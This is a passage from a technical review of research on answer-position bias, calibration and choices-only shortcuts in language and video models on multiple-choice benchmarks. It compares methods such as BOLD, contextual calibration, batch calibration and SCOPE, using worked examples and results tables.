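Loginova and colleagues report the improvements as relative percentages, which makes them look larger. They describe Video-LLaVA's result on STAR as a gain of 7.94%, but the rise from 34.77% to 37.53% is 2.8 percentage points, or about 196 of the 7,098 items. (The uncorrected scores differ slightly from those in the study's main results, by up to 0.6 points.)

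Video-LLaVA had the strongest bias and gained the most. Its spread of recall on STAR fell by 30% in relative terms, to 17.5 points, which still left much of the bias. SeViLA's accuracy changed by less than half a point on every dataset. The researchers call its corrected answers "more truthful" because its recall became more even. More even recall does make the model fairer between options, but with Weighted_BOLD it gave about six fewer correct answers on STAR.

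Sample size made little difference to the basic version. For Video-LLaVA on STAR, BOLD reached 37.45% with a quarter of the items and 37.14% with all of them. Each sampled item needs three extra runs, so sampling a quarter of the items adds three-quarters of a pass through the dataset. Trying all 24 orders of four options on every item would add 23 passes.

### Whether the weighted version needs the answer key

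Weighted_BOLD multiplies the probabilities from each removal by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding them up. The COBYLA optimiser searches for the weights that minimise the spread of recall on part of the sample. The researchers repeat the search on five different splits and average the resulting priors.

Loginova and colleagues call their method unsupervised and write that they wanted a solution "without using correct answers". The basic version fits that description. The weighted version, as they describe it, uses the answer key for the sampled items, because recall cannot be calculated without knowing which option is correct. They then measure its accuracy on the whole dataset, which includes those items.

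The effect on the reported accuracy is probably small, because three weights can do little to fit individual answers. On STAR, the basic version raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy by 2.4 points without the answer key, compared with 2.8 points with tuned weights. The distinction would matter more for a new test with no known answers, where someone could use BOLD but could not tune the weights.

The researchers also tried weights as low as −1. A negative weight reverses the correction for one removal, so that it favours the options the model chose most often with that part removed. If each removal only exposed the bias in the complete items, no weight should need to be negative. But allowing negative weights raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy on STAR further, to 38.31% with half the items as the sample and 39.87% with a quarter. With the quarter sample, the spread of recall fell to 6.9 points.

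On Video-MME, however, these weights left Video-LLaVA slightly less accurate than it was without correction. Loginova and colleagues preferred positive weights, warning that searching for weights that even out recall can make other measures worse. The search may have found a prior that evened out recall on the sampled items, whether or not it described a preference the model had.

### Bias, evidence and the global prior

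The division treats everything in the prior as bias. But as the black-frame results showed, the questions and options often contain evidence about the correct answer, and this evidence also affects the model's output on emptied items.

If the answer key is balanced, averaging over thousands of items removes most of this problem, because evidence may favour a0 in one item and a3 in another. SeViLA's answers to NExT-QA with black frames were often correct but almost evenly spread across the options, so that condition contributed little to the global prior. BOLD barely changed the model's accuracy on the complete items, which was 63.91% without it and 63.92% with it.

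An uneven key would cause more trouble. Suppose a model has no preference for any label, can answer a third of the emptied items from the parts that remain, and guesses evenly on the rest. If the second option is correct for 40% of the items, the model will choose it 30% of the time:

⅓ × 0.40 + ⅔ × 0.25 = 0.30.

BOLD would count the extra five points as bias and make the model less likely to choose the second option, even though the model was right to choose it more often. The study's results avoided this error because the correct answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

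### Correcting each question with a missing image

*Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar correction for models that answer questions about images. The researchers had noticed that these models often answer confidently when there is no image. When LLaVA-1.5 was asked the colour of a fox but given no picture, its answers included brown, grey and blue. Across 80 kinds of object, the models tended to answer "white" to questions about colour and "round" to questions about shape.

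Their method runs each question twice, once with the real image and once without it, and divides the first set of answer probabilities by the second. If a model leans towards "yes" when asked whether the fox is brown, whatever the image shows, the division is supposed to cancel that lean. Contextual calibration, an earlier method for text models, works similarly but uses a prompt with no content.

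Zhang and colleagues tried several replacements for the image, including random noise and entirely black or white pictures. These did not help consistently, and the results varied with the type of question. Removing the image, or replacing it with a meaningless placeholder token, worked better. This casts some doubt on the black frames in BOLD, although the researchers tested images, not video.

They also developed a version for longer answers, which applies the correction to each token as the model writes. With the settings they used, it squares each possible next token's probability with the image and divides by its probability without the image. Squaring gives more weight to what the model predicted with the image. To avoid promoting very unlikely tokens, the method considers only those that had at least a tenth of the most likely token's probability.

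The table compares the two methods on MME, a benchmark with separate scores for object recognition, attribute recognition and reasoning. Higher scores are better.

| Model and method | Objects | Attributes | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, uncorrected | 313 | 260 | 318 |
| Division, image removed | 335 | 315 | 303 |
| Word-by-word correction, placeholder | 318 | 292 | 338 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, uncorrected | 292 | 280 | 357 |
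| Division, image removed | 343 | 320 | 260 |
| Word-by-word correction, placeholder | 352 | 308 | 361 |

Division improved the scores for objects and attributes but lowered those for reasoning, especially in the larger model. This may be because the reasoning tasks depend more on knowledge the model can use without the image. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that predictions from text alone are not always wrong, since they also reflect grammar and common sense.

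The exact numbers are unstable. The smaller model's reasoning score fell from 338 to 280 when the word-by-word correction used a missing image instead of a placeholder. In another of the study's comparisons, the uncorrected 13B model scored 295 on reasoning, 62 points lower than here. The researchers warn that the settings for generating answers can change the scores considerably.

### What is lost when the text contains real evidence

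When each question is corrected separately, the evidence in different questions can't cancel out. For the NExT-QA item about how a boy made music from the piano, a model might give 60% to "press piano keys" without the video and 10% to each of the four other options. With the video, it might give 65% to "press piano keys", 20% to "press the handles" and 5% to each of the others. Dividing the second set of numbers by the first gives about 1.1 for the piano keys and 2 for the handles. The corrected answer is therefore "press the handles", even though the model gave the piano keys more than three times the probability of the handles with the video.

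The same thing would happen to a model that reasoned perfectly. If the text and the image provide independent evidence about the answer, such a model would multiply the probability of each option given the text by a number for how well the option fits the image. Dividing by the text-only probability leaves only the fit with the image. This removes an error if the text-only probability came from a habit such as answering "yes", but it discards useful evidence if that probability came from a real clue in the question.

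Some researchers may want to discard such clues. A vision test arguably shouldn't give credit for answers a model could guess from the text, and a correction could help isolate what the image contributed. But the corrected answer is then no longer the model's best answer, and a drop in accuracy may mean the correction worked as intended.

Zhang and colleagues found this on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images. In some subjects, the model did at least as well with the image removed, and division gave inconsistent results. The word-by-word correction lowered average accuracy from 35.7% to 34.3%. They concluded that MMMU relies too much on text to be a good test of vision, and suggested that poor results from their correction could help identify such benchmarks.

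That conclusion makes sense for subjects in which the model also does well without images. As a general rule, it would make the method hard to fault, because a higher score after correction would count as evidence of bias in the model and a lower score as evidence of a flaw in the benchmark. Measuring accuracy with the image removed tests more directly whether the text gives the answer away.

### Subtracting only the misleading context

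In *Beyond Spurious Signals*, Wu, Huang and Wu (2025) tried to separate misleading cues from real evidence before making the correction. They studied sarcasm and sentiment detection in posts with text and an image. In their sarcasm data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs appeared unusually often in sarcastic posts, so a model could learn to predict sarcasm from them without understanding the post.

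Their method subtracts predictions from text alone and from an image alone, but first masks the parts that carry the core meaning. A language model finds the key passages in the text, and the model's attention (how strongly it draws on each part of the input) identifies the important regions of the image. What remains should be mostly background. For each possible label, the corrected score is

p₀ − αpᵢ − βpₜ,

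where p₀ is the probability from the full post, pᵢ the probability from the masked image alone and pₜ the probability from the masked text alone.

Suppose a model assigns a 55% probability of sarcasm to a post about the weather, 80% when given the masked text and 60% when given the masked image. With α and β both at 0.3, the score for "sarcastic" is 0.55 − 0.18 − 0.24 = 0.13. The score for "not sarcastic" is 0.45 − 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.27, so the prediction changes. Wu and colleagues chose the α and β that gave the best F1 score on a separate set of labelled posts, so their method explicitly depends on correct answers.

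Without task-specific training, Qwen2-VL improved modestly, from 71.9% to 73.2% on sarcasm and from 68.0% to 69.1% on sentiment. These tasks have fixed labels and no list of options to reorder, so the results concern misleading content, not a preference for a1 or the second position. The researchers note that their masking can misidentify which parts matter, and that simple subtraction may not capture how biases and meaning interact.

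They also worked out a rule for when to correct, which compares the probability of the correct label given the full post with its probability given the masked text and given the masked image. If the probability is clearly higher with both masked versions than with the full post, the post needs no correction. If it is clearly lower with one masked version and clearly higher with the other, the method corrects for the one with the lower probability. If it is clearly lower with both, the method corrects for both.

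The rule needs the correct label, so the researchers trained a second model, called a router, to predict the rule's decisions. Adding the router to plain subtraction raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy on sarcasm from 73.2% to 74.9%. But the router was poor at identifying posts that needed a correction. In one analysis, it left 499 of 569 such posts uncorrected.

A more elaborate version used separately trained models for text and image bias. Qwen2-VL then reached 88.4% with the router and 92.4% when the researchers applied the rule directly. Some of that four-point difference comes from giving the system information about the correct label. The rest suggests that a correction could help more if a model could recognise misleading cues without knowing the answer.

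## Prompts with no content at all

The tests so far kept part of each item, which could still contain a clue to the answer. Two experiments with text models removed everything except the format of the prompt. One replaced the text with a placeholder such as "N/A", and the other asked models to choose between strings of random letters.

### Calibrating on "N/A"

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) developed contextual calibration, the method with the placeholder, for OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. They had GPT-3 classify texts by showing it a few labelled examples and then a new text. For instance, the prompt might contain the film reviews "Subpar acting", labelled Negative, and "Beautiful film", labelled Positive, followed by an unlabelled review. The model's answer is whichever label has the higher probability of coming next. The prompt doesn't list the options, so any bias is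 towards a word such as "Positive" rather than a position in a list.

GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the examples in its prompt. Reordering four example reviews could move the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model tested from 54.3% to 93.4%. GPT-3 favoured labels that were common among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On DBPedia, a set of texts spread evenly over 14 topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

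Zhao and colleagues found that these preferences mostly shifted all the probabilities in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 assigned "Positive" a probability above 50% for many negative reviews. Raising the threshold for answering "Positive" to 68% would have made its answers correct 94% of the time.

Finding the best threshold normally takes labelled data. The researchers instead replaced the new review with "N/A", reasoning that an unbiased model would give each label 50%. GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Their correction is

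q = softmax(Wp + b),

where p is the list of label probabilities for a real text and q is the corrected list. They set b to zero. W is a diagonal matrix, and each entry on its diagonal is 1 divided by the probability of one label for the content-free input. Multiplying by W therefore divides each label's probability by the probability it had with "N/A". The softmax does not change which label comes out highest. BOLD uses the same kind of division, but with a prior from partly emptied items.

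Suppose GPT-3 gives a review 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative".

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability with the review | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Second row divided by first | 0.94 | 1.10 |

The answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, the correction simply moves the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

In the main experiments, the researchers averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a mask token (a marker that stands for a hidden word). The table shows some of the results for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models, which have 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

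| Task | Examples in prompt | 2.7B, uncorrected | 2.7B, corrected | 175B, uncorrected | 175B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 0 | 44.7% | 63.2% | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| Text topics (DBPedia) | 0 | 36.0% | 38.7% | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| Question types (TREC) | 8 | 29.3% | 44.3% | 45.6% | 66.9% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 8 | 54.0% | 82.0% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 1 | 49.6% | 50.4% | 62.9% | 62.8% |

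Zhao and colleagues report a maximum gain of 30 points, although the larger model gained 37.7 on DBPedia. The correction helped little when a model was already doing well, as the larger model was on film reviews. It also helped little on RTE, the only task in the table with two texts to compare.

On AGNews, the researchers also used labelled data to find the best possible W. Contextual calibration was nearly as accurate without any labels, which is good evidence that the placeholders measured a real preference on this task.

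The choice of placeholder still mattered. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the placeholder, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues conclude that many good choices exist. But if these inputs were all equally empty and the model's prior were fixed, they should have given the same correction. The ten-point spread among them suggests that the placeholder affects the preference it is supposed to measure.

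### When "N/A" looks like a match

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) raises a more specific objection, about tasks that compare two texts. In QNLI, for example, a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the correct label is "entailment" if it does. A content-free version of this prompt uses "N/A" as both the question and the sentence. Because the two are identical, a model could reasonably take one to entail the other. Similarly, a model given two "N/A"s in a paraphrase task would be correct to label them as having the same meaning.

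In that case the correction can create a bias. Suppose a model isn't biased toward either label but gives "entailment" a probability of 80% when both texts are "N/A". After calibration, it will answer "entailment" only if that probability is above 80%. A real pair for which the model correctly gives "entailment" 70% will now get the wrong label.

Zhou and colleagues tested contextual calibration on 13 tasks with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. They used one example per label in the prompt and averaged the results over five sets of examples. They also report results for their own method, batch calibration.

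| Model and task | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, film reviews (SST-2) | 93.6% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| PaLM 2-S, entailment (QNLI) | 81.2% | 56.9% | 82.5% |
| PaLM 2-S, entailment (MNLI) | 68.5% | 60.1% | 75.1% |
| PaLM 2-S, paraphrases (MRPC) | 66.4% | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| PaLM 2-S, average of 13 tasks | 66.2% | 62.4% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L, film reviews (SST-2) | 93.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
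| PaLM 2-L, entailment (QNLI) | 64.7% | 69.7% | 87.9% |
| PaLM 2-L, entailment (MNLI) | 72.8% | 79.5% | 81.3% |
| PaLM 2-L, paraphrases (MRPC) | 73.2% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| PaLM 2-L, average of 13 tasks | 75.2% | 77.8% | 81.1% |

Contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's QNLI score by 24 points, leaving it not far above chance. It helped with film reviews, which have only one text, so the placeholder has nothing to match. Both results fit the objection. But the larger model gained five points on QNLI and nearly seven on MNLI, and the smaller one gained four on MRPC, where matching placeholders should also have caused trouble. The harm therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

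The direction of the error is also puzzling, because Zhou and colleagues describe the calibrated QNLI predictions as biased towards "entailment". If matching placeholders inflate the probability of "entailment", dividing by that probability should push answers away from it. So if the description is right, something other than the match must have distorted the prior.

Zhou and colleagues also tested domain-context calibration, an existing method that replaces the placeholder with random words from the task's own texts and averages over 20 such inputs. On QNLI, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 65.6%. They suspect that the model found accidental connections between the random words and the examples in the prompt. Matching placeholders probably don't fully explain these failures. The results support the broader claim that a model's answer to a meaningless input can be a poor guide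 to its bias on real texts.

### Estimating the prior from real inputs

Batch calibration does without empty inputs. It runs the model on a batch of M real texts and averages the probability of each label:

prior for label j = (1/M) × the sum of p(label j | text i) over the M texts.

It then divides each label's probability for a text by this average. The texts don't need to be labeled, and about ten were enough for good results.

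Suppose a model gives "entailment" probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% for four pairs of texts. The average is 75%, so only the first two pairs keep that label after the division. If two of the four pairs really are entailments and the model leans towards that answer, this is a sensible correction. If all four are entailments, it turns two correct answers into wrong ones. BOLD has the same problem when the answer key is uneven. A placeholder avoids this problem because its probabilities do not depend on how many real texts belong to each class.

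Batch calibration had the higher average for both models, but it lowered the larger model's accuracy on MRPC by nearly three points. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version whose strength they tuned on labelled data. In a run with the smaller model, this raised accuracy on MRPC from 68.6% to 74.3%, though the average over all 13 tasks rose by only one point.

This method resembles dividing by the model's answer frequencies on complete items, the shortcut that would have worked for Video-LLaVA on STAR. Both methods estimate the bias under the conditions in which it matters, so neither has to assume that an estimate from an artificial prompt also holds for a real one.

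### Choosing between random letters

Neither of these calibration methods measures position bias, because their prompts contain no list of options. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) measures it with a null prompt that has options but no question. The options are strings of random letters, such as "gdohsa" and "qpoifkjy", listed below the text "You must choose one. If you had to pick, which would it be?" The strings change with each prompt, so a preference for a particular string should average out over many trials, leaving the preference for a position in the list.

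Jeong and colleagues tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They list 1,000 null prompts per model in their settings but mention thousands in their description. With four options, both OpenAI models, both Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first option most often. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the last most often and also favoured the third. They compare this pattern to the serial position effect in human memory, where people recall the beginning and end of a list best.

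The null prompt is an unusually clean removal test because it contains no question, image or meaningful option that could point to an answer. However, the task differs from that of an ordinary test item. A model that always picks the first string has followed the instructions, and it might choose more carefully if it were looking for a correct answer.

### Putting correct answers in disfavoured slots

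Jeong and colleagues use the measured preferences to rearrange real tests. Their method, called inverse placement here, puts correct answers more often in the slots a model rarely chose. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of null-prompt choices for the four slots, the probability of placing a correct answer in slot i is

qᵢ = (1/pᵢ) ÷ (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ + 1/p₄).

A small number added to each count keeps the shares above zero. The table shows the calculation for an invented model.

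| | 1st slot | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of null-prompt choices | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 divided by that share | 2.50 | 3.33 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.83 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Chance of a correct guess in that slot | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.192 |

If this model guessed by position alone, it would score 19.2%. The score for any model that guesses this way is 4 divided by the total in the second row. Jeong and colleagues call this score the lucky-rate and prove that it never exceeds 25% and equals 25% only when the model has no position bias.

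Their lucky-rates also roughly show how uneven the null-prompt choices were. By the formula, the least-chosen slot's share must be between a quarter of the lucky-rate and the full lucky-rate.

| Model | Lucky-rate, four options | Share of the least-chosen slot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 20.8% | 5.2% to 20.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.1% | 3.3% to 13.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.9% | 2.2% to 8.9% |
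| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5% | 1.6% to 6.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.4% | 0.9% to 3.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.7% | 0.7% to 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4% | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.1% to 0.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash therefore almost never chose at least one of the four slots. The preferences also changed with the number of options. With five options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lucky-rate was 3.9%, about ten times its rate with four, while GPT-4o-mini's fell to 0.5%.

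### What inverse placement adds

Under inverse placement, a biased model that guesses by position scores less than the 25% it would get on a balanced key. This reduces the credit for lucky guesses, but by a different amount for each model.

Suppose three hypothetical models each know 60% of the answers and guess the rest by position. The first has no bias, the second has the preferences in the invented example, and the third has a lucky-rate of 0.4%. All three score 70% on a balanced key, but under inverse placement they score 70%, 67.7% and 60.2%. Inverse placement therefore gives different scores to models that know the same amount, although Jeong and colleagues say it makes the test equally difficult for all models. A balanced key avoids this problem and is much simpler to make.

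The 25% limit also depends on the model having the same position preferences on real items as on the null prompt. If the invented model's preferences were reversed on real items, so that it chose the fourth slot 40% of the time and the first 10%, it would score 30.8% by position alone. This could realistically happen, since SeViLA's preferred position changed with the form of the item.

Another experiment in the study roughly tests whether these preferences carry over to real questions. For each of four models, Jeong and colleagues moved the correct answers of MMLU questions to the slot the model chose least often on ordinary items. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.4%. If the model could answer some questions and guessed on the rest, guesses would account for about seven points of its original score. It would have lost nearly all seven if it had avoided that slot as completely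 as it avoided the slot it chose least often on the null prompt. The null prompt therefore probably exaggerates its bias on real questions. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%, a larger drop than the eleven points it could have gained by guessing. As with Video-LLaMA, its bias seems to have made it miss some questions it could answer.

SCOPE also removes the option labels and tends to move the wrong option most similar in meaning to the correct one further away from it. The study then sends each question to the model five times, with the options in the same order, and treats consistent answers as a sign of knowledge or of a firm misconception. But a model that always picks the second option is also consistent. On 500 MMLU questions, SCOPE increased the number that Claude 3 Haiku got right all five times from 251 to 332, and the number it got wrong all five times from 67 to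 143. Some of those extra wrong answers could come from position bias, because SCOPE had moved correct answers to positions the model seemed to avoid.

The main score, Answer F1, is higher when a model's consistent answers are right more often than wrong, and when the model is consistent on the questions it mostly gets right. SCOPE raised this score for all eight models on MMLU. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 0.832 to 0.918. With inverse placement but without moving the similar wrong option, it was 0.563, well below the original 0.832. Taken at face value, this means that inverse placement on its own lowered the score. It is hard to see why the position of one wrong option should matter so much.

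Jeong and colleagues also calculate "pure skill" by subtracting the lucky-rate from Answer F1. This favours models with a strong position bias, because they have lower lucky-rates. On MMLU, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a higher Answer F1 than Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.892 against 0.866) but a lower score after the subtraction (0.761 against 0.862), because its choices on the null prompt were more even.

### Accuracy that fell to chance

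Before designing SCOPE, Jeong and colleagues ran a pilot on MMLU to see whether simpler changes would remove the bias. They removed the labels, shuffled the options, or did both.

| Model | Original items | No labels | Shuffled | No labels and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63.0% | 64.8% | 63.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.6% | 67.1% | 64.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84.9% | 84.6% | 83.8% | 25.5% |
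| Llama 3 8B | 67.0% | 61.8% | 62.3% | 26.4% |

Each change alone lowered scores by no more than about five points, but together they reduced every model to roughly chance level. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5-turbo scored slightly below it. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the models had relied on labels and positions for their earlier scores, and that the last column shows their real knowledge.

This can't be right if the shuffling worked as described. Once the options are in random order, choosing by position or label scores 25% on average. To score 83.8% on the shuffled items, Gemini 1.5 Flash must have answered about 78% of them correctly without relying on either. It also scored 84.6% without labels, so it did not need labels to do this. Combining the two changes should not have removed that ability.

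A scoring fault is a much better explanation. Suppose the software shuffled the options but compared the model's choice with the original answer key. The correct text would be in its original slot only a quarter of the time, so even a perfect model would score 25%. All four results are within the random variation around 25% expected with several hundred questions. With the labels in place, the software could have matched answers correctly, which would explain why shuffling alone did no harm. The fault would also explain why the models chose the four slots almost equally often, because they would still have been finding the correct answers, which the shuffling had spread evenly.

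The study's main results support this explanation. SCOPE also removes the labels and rearranges the options, yet Claude 3 Haiku was right all five times on 332 of 500 MMLU questions (66%), and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 379 (76%). Models without real knowledge of the answers could not have done this.

The study shows other signs of careless reporting. The detailed counts for CommonsenseQA, the study's other test, are identical to those for MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistently correct answers on CommonsenseQA rise from 96 to 104 in the text, but from 337 to 398 in a table.

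A similar fault probably did not produce the preferences on the null prompt. It would have matched replies to randomly shuffled slots and made the counts nearly even, but the counts for most of the models were very uneven.

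## Questions removed and options kept

Unlike strings of random letters, real answer options give a model something to reason about. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) includes an item with the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium. A model that saw only these options guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource, and chose trees. If many items are like this one, a model can answer well above chance without seeing the question. The video models in the earlier experiments often did so, but they still had the video, whereas a model given a text item without its question has only the options.

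### Four models without the questions

In a choices-only prompt, the model sees an item's answer options without the question and must give the ID of the correct one. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues tried such prompts on LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and the much smaller Phi-2. The items came from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format.

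Accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The largest gain was for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, which scored 58.5%, 33 percentage points above the baseline.

Position or token bias alone can't produce such a result. A model that ignores the option texts is guessing on every item, so its expected score is the sum b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃ + b₄s₄ from the earlier formula. This sum is a weighted average of the answer key's shares, so it can't exceed the largest share, which is the majority baseline. The models must therefore have used the option texts or remembered the answers.

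The useful cues probably differed between tests. The researchers also trained an older model, T5-Large, on the options alone. On ARC it barely learned anything, which suggests that the larger models used knowledge from their original training. On HellaSwag it reached 72.1%, well above LLaMA-2. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may reveal the correct one.

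### Memorised answers

Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that the models had been trained on the tests and had memorized the answers. To check this, they put the question back and removed anything that could distinguish the options. One prompt listed the correct answer four times, under A, B, C and D. Another listed the four letters with nothing after them, and a third had no list at all. In each case, the model had to give the letter that was correct in the original item.

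Accuracy rose above the majority baseline only once, and only slightly. The researchers found no strong evidence of memorisation, but acknowledged that their prompts would not detect it if a model had trained on the items with the options in a different order. The prompts would also not detect it if a model remembered the text of the correct answer but not its letter, though the model could still recognise that text in a choices-only prompt.

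Apart from lacking the video, the prompt with four empty options is essentially the one Loginova and colleagues used to look for selection bias. They counted how often the model chose each ID, while Balepur and colleagues counted how often it was right. With a balanced key, either method can miss what the other detects. Video-LLaVA's almost constant choice of a1 on STAR would score only about 25%. A model that had memorised the whole key would score 100% and choose each letter equally often, so the counts would show no bias. Finding no memorisation therefore doesn't show that the four text models had no preference for particular letters.

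### One option at a time

The second explanation was individual priors, the preferences for particular option texts described earlier. A model might instead compare the options and pick the one that stands out, such as the only even number in a list. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers showed the models one option at a time, still without the question, and asked whether it was true or false.

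They then converted the four judgements into a score for the item:

- 0.25 if the model called every option false, since it would have to guess.
- 0 if it called the correct option false and at least one other option true.
- 1 divided by the number of options it called true, if the correct option was among them.

A model that called both trees and coal true would therefore get 0.5 for the item about resources.

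On ARC and MMLU, models did better when they saw all the options together than when they judged each one separately. The same was true of LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it did better seeing all the options without the question than judging each option separately with the question. Mixtral and Phi-2 did better on HellaSwag when they judged the options separately. The researchers left Falcon out because it did very badly at judging single options. They concluded that cues in individual options don't fully explain choices-only accuracy, and that models may also compare the options.

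The scoring rule makes this conclusion less secure. Suppose a model rates the four options as 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% likely to be true, and the first is correct. It labels all four true and scores 0.25, although choosing the option with the highest rating would have given the right answer without comparing the options' content. The solved examples may have made this problem worse, because about half of them were labelled "True", while only a quarter of the test options were correct. The lower scores could therefore partly reflect models labelling too many options true.

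### Guessing the missing question

The third explanation was that models work out what the question might have been. The researchers asked each model to write a question for a list of options, then answer its own question using the same list. Compared with an ordinary choices-only prompt, accuracy was about the same on ARC and MMLU, and higher for three of the four models on HellaSwag.

A model could have ignored its invented question and looked at the options again. To check this, the researchers replaced the invented question with a random one from the same test, which lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations. The invented questions were therefore more informative than random ones, or at least less misleading.

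The two methods also tended to succeed on the same items, but the agreement was only moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Guessing the question is probably only one of several things a model does with a list of options.

The researchers then read some of the questions LLaMA-2 invented for ARC. Among 50 cases in which it chose the correct answer, 43 of its questions could be answered by one of the listed options, and about 18 of those (42%) had the same meaning as the original. Similarly, for an item about why electricians wear rubber boots and gloves, Falcon asked why people who work with electrical equipment wear rubber-soled shoes.

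In the 50 cases where LLaMA-2 chose a wrong answer, none of its questions matched the original. Some were sensible but had a different option as their answer. One original question was which of aluminium, copper, plastic and water was least likely to let electricity flow. LLaMA-2 instead asked which was the best conductor, and correctly answered copper.

Selecting cases by whether the answer was correct makes it hard to tell how much question-guessing contributes overall. A separate sample of 100 cases gives a better idea. One of the researchers, who had access to Google, marked every option that answered the invented question. The score was 1 if only the correct option qualified, 1/2 if one other option also qualified, and so on.

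| LLaMA-2's invented question | Share of cases | Average score | Contribution to overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option answered it | 15% | 0 | 0 points |
| It matched the original | 28% | 1 | 28 points |
| It was answerable but different | 57% | 0.293 | 17 points |

The overall score would be about 45%, and more than three-fifths of that would come from questions that matched the original. Accuracy on the questions that didn't match was only slightly better than random guessing. This result comes from one model on one fairly easy science test, but it shows that removing a question doesn't always remove the information in it.

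### Models that reason before answering

In the 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues tested twelve newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered 1,000 items from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions. The researchers ran every test with and without the question, and with and without written reasoning before the answer.

Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 or 27 of the 36 combinations of model and test when models had the question (the paper gives both numbers), but in only 15 when they saw just the answer choices. Here are the choices-only results for six of the models on the two tests where most questions have four options.

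| Model | ARC, direct answer | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

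GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC with the questions removed. Making GPT-5 mini reason for longer produced only a slight further gain, so most of the ability to answer from the options alone doesn't seem to depend on long written reasoning.

The researchers also added "I don't know" as an extra option for these six models. This matters for the removal test because a model forced to pick an ID may show a preference it would not act on if it could decline. Accuracy usually fell by a few points. For example, GPT-5 mini's score on ARC with reasoning fell from 52.9% to 48.5%. Every model's accuracy stayed well above 25%, so the models still often chose the right answer.

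To find out how the models chose, the researchers read 180 ARC traces (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model. In some traces, the model recalled facts about the options or eliminated those that were false statements. In others, it looked for patterns or guessed the missing question. Sometimes the model relied on shallow cues, for example when it preferred 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list.

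When the model guessed the missing question and answered correctly, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, its guess matched 9% and 13% of the time. Shallow cues were more common in failed attempts on ARC, but no strategy significantly predicted success or failure on MMLU. The researchers also list traces that contradict the final answer as a significant predictor of failure on ARC, but their regression gives this result a p-value of 0.067, above their threshold of 0.05.

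### Whether the traces explain the answers

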